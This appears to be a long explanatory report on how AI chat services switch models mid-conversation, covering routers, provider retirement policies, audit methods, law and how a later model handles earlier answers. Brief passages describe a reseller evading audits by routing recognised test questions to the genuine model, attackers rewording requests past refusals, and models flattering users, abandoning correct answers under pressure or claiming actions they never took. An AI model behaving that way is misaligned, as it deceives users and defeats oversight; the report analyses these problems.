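All of these calculations assume that the service diverts requests at random, but the routers in chat services divert messages based on their difficulty or subject. ChatGPT's safety router of September 2025 moved emotional and sensitive messages to another model. Someone who sent it the letter "x" every hour, or asked it to pick a color, would probably have seen no switches, however many requests they sent. In that case, the 59 requests in the example would not rule out a switch for a user who writes about a death in the family.

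Ordinary messages are better probes than neutral ones, but they may still miss a change. Anthropic expected Fable 5's hidden safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an auditor would need to randomly sample about 10,000 typical requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. She would then have to recognize that the answer was weaker than usual.

To test for a content router, an auditor needs a good guess about what triggers it, so that she can send messages of that kind. She also needs answers to the same messages from a service without the router, or from before it was introduced.

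A dishonest reseller can exploit the same weakness by sending any test question it recognizes to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Miao and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both warn that their estimates fail in that case. Fang and colleagues partly address this by generating new questions for each audit and varying the wording so that they resemble a customer's own. The same trick would work against log-probability tracking, although Chauvin and colleagues think a provider caught using it would risk more damage to its reputation than one that had simply made an unannounced update.

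### One user's conversation

The Lisbon user has even less evidence than an auditor. She has one answer from each model, and they respond to different questions. She can't see log-probabilities or set the temperature in the chat window. If she asks for turn 4 again, the new answer comes from the later model, so she can't get another sample from the earlier one.

An outside monitor may not be able to help her either. During a fault like the misrouting of Claude requests in August 2025, the monitor's requests could all go to the right servers while some of hers went to the wrong ones.

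She could find out much more directly from logs. A provider could record which snapshot wrote each turn, along with the system prompt version, the reasoning effort and any routing decision. She could then see, without any statistics, that different models wrote turns 2 and 4. The logs would also have to cover the serving setup, because the model's name was correct throughout the 2025 misrouting, and she would have to trust the provider to keep them accurate.

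A paired replay would show whether the change mattered to her. Someone with access to both models sends turns 1 to 3 to each 20 times. If the earlier model confirms the full refund 19 times and the later one 12 times, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The replay tests her actual question instead of an arbitrary letter, but it doesn't show which model wrote the answer on her screen. Like other replays, it is reliable only for a single answer and possible only while the earlier model is available.

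A provider could make the check more precise by recording the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in an answer. Most of the tests above compare large sets of answers, but *DiFR* (2025) checks outputs against a reference model that uses the same seed. The right model should then choose nearly the same tokens again, so in principle a single long answer could show whether the named model wrote it. For a closed model, only the provider has the weights to run that check, unless it gives an outside auditor access.

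## What consistency should users and auditors be able to expect?

Providers make most of their promises about consistency to developers, whose products can break when a model changes. The company behind the Lisbon travel app can choose a model by its exact name, usually learns weeks or months ahead when the provider will retire it, and can see the name of the model that wrote each answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT about the same hotel gets much less control and information.

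### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

The table compares the three companies' APIs. The notice periods come from OpenAI's deprecation policy, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the July 2026 version of Google's guide to its Gemini models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Dated snapshots | Every model ID | "Stable" models, which "usually don't change" |
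| Name that can move | chat-latest and similar names | Short names of some older models | Names ending in "latest", with two weeks' notice by email |
| Minimum notice before retirement | Six months; three for specialized and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | Two weeks for previews; none stated for stable models |
| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Often go to a newer model |
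| Label on each reply | Model name | Model name, plus a marker when a fallback takes over | Model version |

All three companies also publish dated release notes, which make it possible to check how well they keep these promises.

OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 in the API on December 11, 2026, 16 months after the model's release. But on October 14 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, with only three months' notice. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company cited neither in the announcement in its list of retirements.

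Anthropic gives each new model an earliest retirement date, one year after its release. It used to give longer notice of retirements, such as 189 days for Claude Opus 3 in 2025. For every retirement announced since December 2025, it has given 60 to 62 days' notice, barely more than the minimum. Amazon and Google, which also sell access to Claude, can set their own dates.

Google's model names have been the least dependable. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on August 13, 2026, at an introductory price that was supposed to last until December 31. On October 8, 56 days later, Google reported that it was sending all requests for 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. No earlier entry in its change log had announced this.

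On September 18, Google told existing users that it would keep serving its Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". It gave that notice on November 2, and from December 1 it redirected requests for 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash and requests for 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash-Lite. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, also lists a redirect from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, due on December 15 with two weeks' notice. Google had released Argon on October 13 as its most capable model.

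Redirecting requests to newer models is meant to keep apps running, but those models reject some settings that the older ones accepted. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that this makes a silent reroute worse than a shutdown, because some requests fail while the rest get normal-looking answers from a different model at a different price. Phone apps are especially vulnerable because an installed app keeps requesting the old model until its user updates it.

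Google instead shut down the general-use 2.5 models on its Agent Platform, a separate service. Google Cloud tells customers that requests to a retired model typically return an error. So developers got either an error or an unfamiliar model, depending on which Google service they had chosen.

### What chat users get

OpenAI has given ChatGPT users widely varying notice before removing a model. According to its release notes, users had 15 days' notice for GPT-4o, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to developers through the API, where it is due to shut down 11 months later.

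Anthropic did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* gave May 15, 2026 as the date it would leave the Claude app's menu, while API customers could use it until November 30. In both cases the company kept running the model long after chat users lost it, so computing capacity alone can't explain the earlier cutoff. Google also offers different models in its app depending on what users pay. TechRadar's *Google is changing which models you can access* warned users on Google's free and Plus plans that they were about to lose some Gemini models.

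Labels are less complete in apps too. The Claude app names the replacement model after a safety fallback. In October 2025, OpenAI promised only that ChatGPT would continue to name the active model when asked.

ChatGPT's release notes cover some changes to the serving setup, but not always promptly. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also mistakenly shortened the time at the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more thought. OpenAI restored Extended on February 4 and described all of these changes in an entry with that date. For 25 days, users who chose Extended had received a shorter thinking time under the same model name.

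### What a fixed version doesn't fix

Developers can avoid planned changes to the weights by pinning a snapshot, but they can't pin the request router, the safety classifiers or the software that picks each token. Anthropic tells developers that if a previously stable model starts to behave differently, a change to this infrastructure is the most likely cause.

The fallback model may change too, because Anthropic can change which one it recommends. Anthropic suggests that developers name the fallback themselves if they want a model they have already tested for their application. For the Lisbon travel app, this would mean testing both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on refund questions, then naming Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback.

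When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it.

Even if nothing about the system changes, the answers still vary. Suppose a fixed model confirms the 48-hour refund rule 95% of the time and gives some other answer 5% of the time. If two users ask the same question, the chance that exactly one of them gets the confirmation is

2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

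A provider can promise that each kind of answer will appear about as often as before, but it can't sensibly promise that every answer will be the same.

Developers could previously reduce this variation by lowering the temperature setting. Anthropic first blocked changes to the setting on newer models, then removed it from its API in the version dated October 21, 2026. Google deprecated its temperature setting in July. Having fewer settings may suit many developers, but auditors lose a way to make answers repeatable. Detection methods that need a very low temperature also no longer work on these models.

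### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Content Directive, adopted in 2019, comes closest to protecting a chat user. It covers consumers who pay for a digital service and many who provide personal data instead. Article 19 applies to changes to a continuing service that go beyond keeping it up to the agreed standard. A company may make such a change only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company explains the change clearly.

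If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also tell her reasonably far in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. She can then cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. This right doesn't apply if the company lets her keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the agreed standard.

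The rule fits the retirement of a model that a subscriber relied on. Suppose a Plus subscriber in Portugal had used GPT-4o every day for her work and its replacement was clearly worse for it. She could reasonably argue that the change was more than minor. But her remedy would be weak, because a monthly subscriber can cancel soon anyway, and cancelling doesn't bring GPT-4o back or correct a wrong answer about a hotel.

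Article 19 fits a handoff between turns less well. If the contract describes a service that chooses among several models, moving one message to another model is probably part of the service, not a modification of it, though introducing the router could be a modification. The directive doesn't mention AI models, so a court would have to decide which changes count as modifications. The directive protects consumers, so it generally doesn't cover businesses that buy API access.

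The EU AI Act deals with models more directly, but mostly through documents that users never see. A company that provides a general-purpose model must keep its technical documentation up to date and supply information to companies that build on the model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. But when the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI could therefore retrain a model many times without creating a new one under the Act.

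The Act also requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, but it doesn't require them to name the model or announce a handoff.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one, these developers must publish its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

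California's SB 53 doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to need a new report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, now follows SB 53 closely and also requires reports for new or substantially modified models.

Neither state law would have helped the Lisbon user. Moving her conversation from one released model to another is not a new release, and both models may already have reports. A shorter thinking time or a faulty routing rule is also unlikely to count as a substantial modification, because the law mainly addresses catastrophic risk. None of these laws clearly requires a company to tell a user that a different model has answered her next message.

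### Approving changes before they happen

Medical software has a similar problem. If a company improves an AI program that looks for fractures in X-rays, the program may need a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Requiring one for every improvement would slow useful updates. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

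In the plan, the company first describes the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the program on images from a new type of scanner. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release the update, including the results each version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will control the risks. If a later update stays within the plan and passes the tests, the company can release it without a new submission. If the update fails the tests, the company should not release it under the plan. Under the guidance, companies should also inform users of updates.

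A chat provider could publish a similar plan. The plan might let the provider change tone and speed without advance notice if the new version passes fixed tests of factual accuracy, safety and keeping earlier commitments. For the Lisbon travel app, one test could use 300 conversations in which an earlier model correctly stated a refund rule. If the new model contradicts none of them, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of contradiction is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 conversations without a contradiction.

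The comparison is limited because a fracture detector has one narrow purpose and a right answer for each image. No set of tests can cover everything people use ChatGPT for, from homework to grief. The FDA also reviews a medical company's plan before the changes begin, whereas a chat provider that wrote its own limits could choose ones that are easy to meet. The approach would work best for products with a defined job, such as an assistant that answers questions about hotel bookings.

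### Six possible guarantees

The table runs from the weakest guarantee to the strongest.

| Guarantee | Benefit | Main cost | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public change log | Connects a strange answer to a known change | Staff time, and some information for rivals | Anyone can read it; only the provider knows what is missing |
| Label on each reply | Shows where a handoff happened | A more cluttered screen | The provider; outside tests can catch some false labels |
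| Notice before a change | Gives people time to test or save their work | Slower updates | Anyone, by comparing dates |
| Choice to pause instead of switch | Lets the user decide whether to accept the new model | Interrupted work | The user |
| Fixed version for a set period | Makes tests and workflows last | Computing capacity for old models | Customers, partly, by repeating tests |
| Tested limits on changes in behavior | Protects the answers themselves | Many tests and some delayed releases | An independent auditor with both versions |

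A change log is useful and easy to keep, but it doesn't show a user whether a change reached their conversation. In August 2025, misrouted Claude requests affected some people and not others on the same day. Providers can also log only the changes they know about. Outsiders can at least make it harder to rewrite the log later. Releasebot, for example, stores the date it first detected each of Google's entries. It first detected the entry dated December 1, 2026 on December 3, though it may simply have been slow to collect it.

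Labels would help chat users more. Anthropic already puts the necessary information in its API, so showing it would take little extra work. The app could display a line only when the model changes and let users click on any older answer to see which model wrote it. A model name alone would not reveal a change in thinking time, so the label should also include a number that changes with the serving setup. In November 2023, OpenAI added a similar code, called a "system fingerprint", to answers from some API models so that developers could notice changes that the model's name doesn't show.

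It is reasonable to expect advance notice of model retirements and planned changes to defaults, but not of bugs the provider hasn't found. The notice should be long enough to act on. Two weeks may be enough for a chat user to finish a piece of writing with a familiar model, but it is too short for a company that has to repeat a safety review, find the new model's weaknesses and rewrite its instructions.

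Claude's safety fallbacks already have an option to pause. Pausing also works well when a quota runs out, because a programmer may prefer to wait for the stronger model. It is a poor choice for someone in a crisis, who needs an answer now. A service could offer a pause for quota limits and most classifier decisions, but still switch immediately in emergencies and label the switch.

A fixed version matters much more to developers than to most chat users. The travel company can spend a week testing a model if it knows the model will stay available for a year. If the provider then redirects the name after 56 days, the company has to redo most of that work. For paying developers, a year of availability followed by an error message seems a reasonable default. Those who prefer a redirect could turn it on, as they now do with safety fallbacks.

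OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't promise ordinary customers tested limits on how much answers can change when the model changes. Such limits would protect users most directly, because a person who asks about a refund cares about the answer, not which model gives it. The tests would have to count changed answers as well as measure average scores, since the average can stay nearly steady while many answers change, as happened with GPT-4's medical exam results in 2023. In a booking service, each changed answer could contradict something the company had already told a customer.

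Ordinary chat users can reasonably expect a change log that covers the serving setup, a label on each reply, notice of planned retirements and, outside emergencies, the choice to pause. All four are technically practical, and each is already offered in some form by at least one of the three companies. Tested limits on how much answers may change make more sense where an organization relies on the answers and can specify what would count as a harmful change.

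### The case against strict guarantees

Some changes have to be made without advance notice. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content. A two-week notice period would have left the faulty version running. OpenAI's exception for safety and compliance is sensible, as long as the company explains each use of it soon afterwards. The EU directive similarly excludes changes needed to keep a service up to standard.

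The o4-mini case also supports keeping old versions, since OpenAI needed one to go back to. It had already rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update in April. A company that deleted each version when it released the next would have no quick way to reverse a mistake.

An old model can be a risk even if it is popular. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reports that a critic named Terre argued GPT-4o was especially prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and saw the passionate campaign to keep it as evidence of the problem. It would go too far to treat every complaint about a lost model as a reason to remove it, since the developers who valued GPT-4o for routine work had no such attachment. Still, the risk Terre described is why a fixed version needs an end date, and why a provider should be free to add a safety check to it before then.

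Old models also occupy chips. Anthropic says it retires them to ensure capacity for new releases, and Google gave a similar reason in September 2026 when it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users. Frequent releases increase the number of models a company has to keep running. Google released four general-purpose Flash models between May 19 and September 2, 2026, and a promise to keep each model available for a year would have required it to run all four until May 2027.

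Some companies can afford to keep old models running. Anthropic currently lists 16 active model names and still runs two more that it has deprecated, although some of these names share the same underlying model. Customers who need an old version can also pay for it. OpenAI, for example, lets some developers buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown. A small business or a university may be unable to afford that, so the standard period still matters.

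Labels can help attackers if they name the safety rule behind every refusal, because someone can then reword a request until it is no longer refused. Anthropic made a version of this argument for the hidden safeguards it abandoned in June 2026. But a provider can name the model that answered without revealing how the classifier works or which words caused the switch. Attackers can often detect a switch from the answers anyway, so hiding it mainly hurts ordinary users.

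Anthropic's current API shows that a company can accept this trade-off. It marks the handoff openly and charges for some refusals, which makes attacks more expensive without hiding the switch from everyone else.

Many users want the better model as soon as it is ready. Freezing versions by default would leave most people with more mistakes to serve the few who need stability. The default can keep changing to the newest model while people who need the old version choose to stay on it for a while. That choice also helps when a customer disagrees with the provider about which model is better. In the forum thread *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), one developer reported that Gemini 3 Flash did worse on his company's own tests even after he had adjusted the prompts. Another said that 3.1 Flash-Lite, the closest match in speed and performance, still fell well short. Two posts can't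 show how common this is, and neither developer published his results, but they do show why a company should be able to run its own tests before the provider moves its requests to a new model.

### Why an audit result needs a date

An auditor always tests a model's weights together with a serving setup, on a particular day. A result such as "Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the right refund rule 94% of the time" therefore describes that whole system on that date. If she ran an API test in September 2026 and a colleague repeated it in November with the same model name, the colleague would have tested Gemini 3.8 Flash.

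An auditor who tested GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT at the Extended setting on January 20, 2026 would have a similar problem, because OpenAI had accidentally shortened the thinking time at the time. The same test on February 10 could give a different score even if the weights were identical. Without the release note, the auditor might conclude that OpenAI had released a better model.

The table lists what an auditor would need to keep when examining turn 4 of the Lisbon conversation after a safety fallback in the API.

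| Record | Example | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | claude-fable-5 | The developer |
| Model that answered | claude-opus-4-8 | The developer, from the API response |
| Reason for the handoff | Cybersecurity classifier | The developer, from the marker in the answer |
| Full input | Turns 1 to 3, system prompt, tool results | The developer |
| Settings | Thinking level, length limit, permitted fallbacks, API version | The developer |
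| Serving setup | Versions of the classifier, router and sampling software | Only the provider |
| Time | Date and hour of the request | The developer and the provider |

In a chat app, most of this information is available only to the provider. The user can save the visible text and any label on the reply, but she can't normally see the system prompt or the exact settings.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) testing software, can collect much of this record automatically. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the software records which model the tester requested and which one answered for every response, including when sticky routing sends later requests straight to the fallback model. It also counts the fallbacks in each test case and marks in the transcript where the handoff happened. An auditor can filter the results to find every case that involved a second model.

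How an auditor records refusals can change what a score means. By default, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary answer, which typically scores zero, so the score doesn't distinguish it from a failed attempt. The auditor can instead make Inspect report an error, or let a fallback model answer and report those cases separately. If she mixes the fallback answers with Fable's, the score reported for Fable may partly measure Opus's performance.

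Inspect's fallback feature works only with Anthropic's own API and can store only what that API reports. It wouldn't reveal a fault in Anthropic's servers that left the model name unchanged, or a reseller that reported a false name. UK AISI states that when a fallback answers, the API doesn't report why the first model refused, but Anthropic describes a marker that includes the category of the refusal. These descriptions conflict, perhaps because one is older, so an auditor would be wise to save the raw response along with the software's summary.

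She should also keep her records somewhere the provider doesn't control. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its dashboard for running evaluations that November 30, and recommended that customers move to another tool.

Auditors can use records to explain an old result, but they need the old model to reproduce it. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes away access researchers need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights of its models and hopes to make past ones publicly available again at some point. Storing weights is far cheaper than keeping them ready to serve millions of people, so a provider could keep retired models in storage and load one for a few days when an approved auditor needs it. The auditor would also need the old serving setup.

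Until providers offer such access, the auditor's best chance to compare two models is during the notice period, when she can run the same test on both and record how often the answers differ. Claude Opus 4.5 and its recommended replacement, Opus 5.5, will both be available in the API until January 22, 2027, which gives her 60 days from the announcement. Users of Gemini 3.7 Flash who relied on Google's change log had no notice period, because they learned about the replacement only after it had begun answering their requests.

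## How should a model handle earlier answers it did not write or no longer accepts?

OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary ChatGPT conversations on December 23, 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). If Sol writes turn 2 of the Lisbon conversation on December 22 and the user returns on December 24, another model will have to handle the refund rule. Advance notice and labels can show her that the model has changed, but they don't determine what the new model should write about an earlier answer it did not write.

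### Three positions on ownership

The model could speak for the whole assistant and take responsibility for every earlier turn. If the refund rule was wrong, turn 4 would begin "I told you 48 hours, and that was a mistake." The best argument for this is that the company chose to present the user with one assistant in one window. A bank clerk who takes over a customer's file says "we told you", so the customer doesn't have to work out which employee to complain to.

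"I told you" is true if "I" means the assistant in the app, since turn 2 does contain the rule, but false if it means the model now running. Most users probably take it to mean the assistant, so the phrase alone does little harm. It is a bigger problem when the model describes how it arrived at the answer. "I checked the hotel's terms earlier" describes work that the later model didn't do and may have no record of. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a false claim of this kind when it said it remembered the thinking behind a bug fix that Claude had written.

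Alternatively, the model could speak only for itself by saying, "A different model wrote that. I would have said seven days." The later model never saw the reasoning behind turn 2 and has no reason to defend a mistake it didn't make. But this reply leaves the user with two answers and nobody who takes responsibility for either, since she can't complain to the earlier model, which may no longer be running. The model may also be wrong about who wrote the text. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful coding work when researchers asked about it, so a model with this policy would sometimes blame a predecessor that didn't exist.

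The remaining position is that a model should correct an earlier wrong answer whether or not it wrote it, without claiming authorship. It can say "The earlier answer in this chat said 48 hours, and that was wrong," which is true whichever model wrote turn 2, and then explain what the user can do about it. The risk is that the model adds confusing detail. Someone who wants her money back doesn't need a paragraph about routers and model versions, and if every reply included one, she would soon stop reading them.

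The model can manage that problem by correcting every error that matters to the user but mentioning the change of model only if she asks or if it affects what she should do or expect. With that limit, the best default is to correct earlier answers without claiming to have written them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public document about how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. The new version is organized around five values that include honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under a new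 section on human oversight, the model should also make errors and risks visible.

Earlier answers do not bind the model either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from the previous October, gave assistant messages no authority as instructions. A model that found the 48-hour rule in turn 2 could depart from it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes without excessive anxiety and to avoid creating false impressions, even through technically true statements. A business that builds a product on Claude can have it keep the underlying model confidential, but Claude should not deny being Claude. It should also never "deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know" (quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*).

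Neither company appears to have written a rule for a model that takes over partway through a conversation. OpenAI's release note for the October update, which Releasebot reproduces, lists new guidance on context, memory, personalization, human agency and oversight, but none on handoffs.

The general rules don't specify whose mistakes count as the model's own. OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" throughout the Spec instead of "the assistant", and Anthropic writes about "Claude". Both names cover many models. If Fable 5 writes turn 2 and Opus 4.8 writes turn 4, Claude wrote both, so perhaps Opus should take responsibility for a mistake in turn 2. Or each model might be responsible only for its own answers.

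The honesty rules exclude some replies on either reading. "I checked that earlier" is false if the later model did no checking. "I never said that" may be technically true, but it falsely implies that the assistant never told the user about the 48 hours.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In its own tests, OpenAI measured overall compliance with the Spec at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

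### The company answers for every model it uses

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares after their grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

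The case went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. For this, a customer has to show that:

- the company owed them a duty of care
- its statement was untrue or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- they reasonably relied on the statement
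- they lost money as a result

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The case didn't involve a change of model, but its reasoning extends easily to one. If a company can't treat its chatbot as a separate party, it can hardly treat the model that wrote turn 2 as one. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and by the same reasoning they shouldn't have to check turn 4 against turn 2.

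Business Law Today points out that the decision has limited weight as a precedent because it did not come from a court. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a better-prepared company might have had a stronger defense.

Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result on May 12, 2026, when it issued an order against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued over the company's chatbot. The chatbot answered three questions about the qualifications of the company's two managing doctors and gave them a different specialist title each time. The doctors held none of the three, and two of the titles don't exist.

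Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could trace the cause of a particular answer, and that a contractor had built it and trained it only on accurate texts. The court still treated the answers as the company's own conduct. It found that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot because the company had used a prompt instruction and a keyword filter to stop the false answers after the complaint. Companies also control which model they use, or at least which service they buy it from, so the same reasoning should apply after a handoff. The judgment concerns misleading advertising, not refunds, and it was not final in June 2026, when CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) recorded that the court had allowed an appeal.

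DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States as of June. But California's AB 316 already bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether its system caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

A Chinese case had the opposite outcome. A man surnamed Liang asked an AI platform about a university, and it gave the wrong location for the main campus. It insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled the developer didn't have to pay. The platform was answering a general question about another institution, whereas Air Canada's chatbot was describing the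 airline's own fares.

The Lisbon user's legal position therefore depends heavily on whose assistant she uses. If the hotel's own assistant states the wrong refund rule, she has a good claim against the hotel. If ChatGPT states it, the hotel never told her anything, and a claim against OpenAI would be much harder to win. Either way, her claim is against a company, and the company shouldn't avoid liability by showing that another model wrote turn 2.

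A quick correction helps both the customer and the company. Suppose the real cancellation deadline is seven days before arrival, and she asks her question ten days before. If the model corrects the mistake in turn 4, she has three days to cancel without losing anything. If it repeats the mistake, she may lose the price of the room, and the company may have to pay for it.

### A factual error

All the sample replies for the Lisbon conversation are recommendations. None of the handoff studies measured how users react to wording like this.

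The later model should check the refund rule before correcting it, because its disagreement is weak evidence that the earlier answer is wrong. Suppose the earlier model gets such rules right 80% of the time and the later one 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one is right, or when both are wrong in different ways.

| Who is right | Probability | Share of disagreements |
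|---|---|---|
| Later model only | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 64% |
| Earlier model only | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 29% |
| Neither | At most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 7% |

So even a clearly better model would be wrong in more than a third of the cases where it disagreed with its predecessor. If it can open the hotel's terms, it should do so before answering. Suppose she is writing on a Monday and arrives on the Thursday of the following week. The reply could then be:

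> No, three days' notice isn't enough for a full refund. The earlier answer in this chat gave the wrong deadline. The hotel's terms require seven days' notice, so you would need to cancel by this Thursday to get all your money back.

The reply starts with her question, admits the error in one sentence and gives her a date to act on. It keeps everything else in turn 2, such as the hotel and the price. It doesn't mention the change of model, because she would do the same thing if one model had written both answers.

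If the model can't check, it should tell her that and suggest the safer course:

> The earlier answer was 48 hours, but I can't confirm that, and some hotels require a week. I'd check your booking confirmation before Thursday.

A user's objection alone isn't a good reason to withdraw an answer. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a UNESCO and University College London study in which researchers argued with 15 models about climate questions the models had answered correctly. All 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection. A later model that readily disowns its predecessor's answers could make this worse, since it can give way without admitting a mistake of its own.

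### A promise

Suppose turn 2 had promised to remind the user before the cancellation deadline. If the service has a reminder tool, the later model should check whether a reminder exists and set one if it doesn't. If there is no such tool, the earlier model couldn't have kept the promise either, and the user needs to know that while she can still act:

> Earlier in this chat, you were promised a reminder before the cancellation deadline. I can't send reminders from here, so I suggest setting an alarm for Wednesday evening.

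A promise that costs the company money is harder to handle. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer who bargained a shop's chatbot up to an 80% discount and got a coupon code from it. The code didn't work, but the customer paid a deposit on a large order anyway. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, such disputes can depend on whether the company led the customer to reasonably believe that its agent could make the offer. A 20% discount from an official booking assistant is easier to believe than an 80% one. In a lawsuit reported in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, the plaintiff goes further and argues that OpenAI is bound by a contract that ChatGPT tried to sign.

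The later model can't decide such a question for the company. It shouldn't honor the offer without authority, but it also shouldn't tell the customer that the offer was never valid:

> The earlier message offered you 20% off your next booking. I can't apply that discount myself, but I can send the message to the booking team, who can tell you whether they will honor it.

The change of model is irrelevant here too. If anything, mentioning it could sound like an excuse for breaking the promise.

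### Advice the new model would not give

Suppose the earlier model had suggested that if the user missed the deadline, she could tell the hotel she was ill. The later model won't help her lie. It can withdraw the suggestion without scolding her for an idea that came from the assistant:

> I'd drop the earlier suggestion to tell the hotel you're ill, since it isn't true. I can help you write to them and ask to move your dates instead.

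A refusal isn't enough if the earlier advice is dangerous. If turn 2 had recommended taking sleeping tablets with wine on the flight, a cautious later model might decline to discuss doses at all. The user would still have the bad advice on her screen. The model should warn her even if she has moved on to another subject:

> Please don't take the sleeping tablets with wine. An earlier answer suggested it, but the combination can dangerously slow your breathing. A pharmacist can tell you what is safe for the flight.

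Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads the new Spec to mean that the model should warn people about bad decisions but leave the decisions to them. This approach suits advice given by an earlier model. The later model can explain why it would now advise against something without pretending that the user never received the advice.

Mentioning the change of model is more useful after a refusal than after a factual error. If a safety check has moved the conversation to a stricter model, the assistant may suddenly refuse a harmless task it was helping with a minute ago, and the user could easily conclude that she has done something wrong. Saying "This chat has moved to another model with different limits" explains the refusal and lets her decide whether to switch back.

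### An action already taken

If the assistant has booked a room, the booking exists even if the later model would not have made it. The later model should look it up before doing anything else. A tool result with a confirmation number is good evidence of a booking, but the sentence "I've booked it for you" is not, because models sometimes describe actions they haven't carried out.

The later model could also make the opposite mistake and book the same room again, because after a handoff in the middle of an answer it may not see its predecessor's tool calls.

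> You have a confirmed booking, number LX204, and I haven't changed it. I can cancel it for a full refund until Thursday. Would you like me to?

Under OpenAI's rules, the model should also disclose side effects. When OpenAI added principles for agents to the Spec in September 2025, it told agents to prefer reversible actions and to disclose irreversible ones. Mowshowitz notes that in the new version a user can override the rule on side effects. Unless she has, the later model should report an inherited mistake and ask before reversing it. If the earlier model booked a non-refundable room against her wishes, cancelling it at once might lose her money that a phone call to the hotel might have saved.

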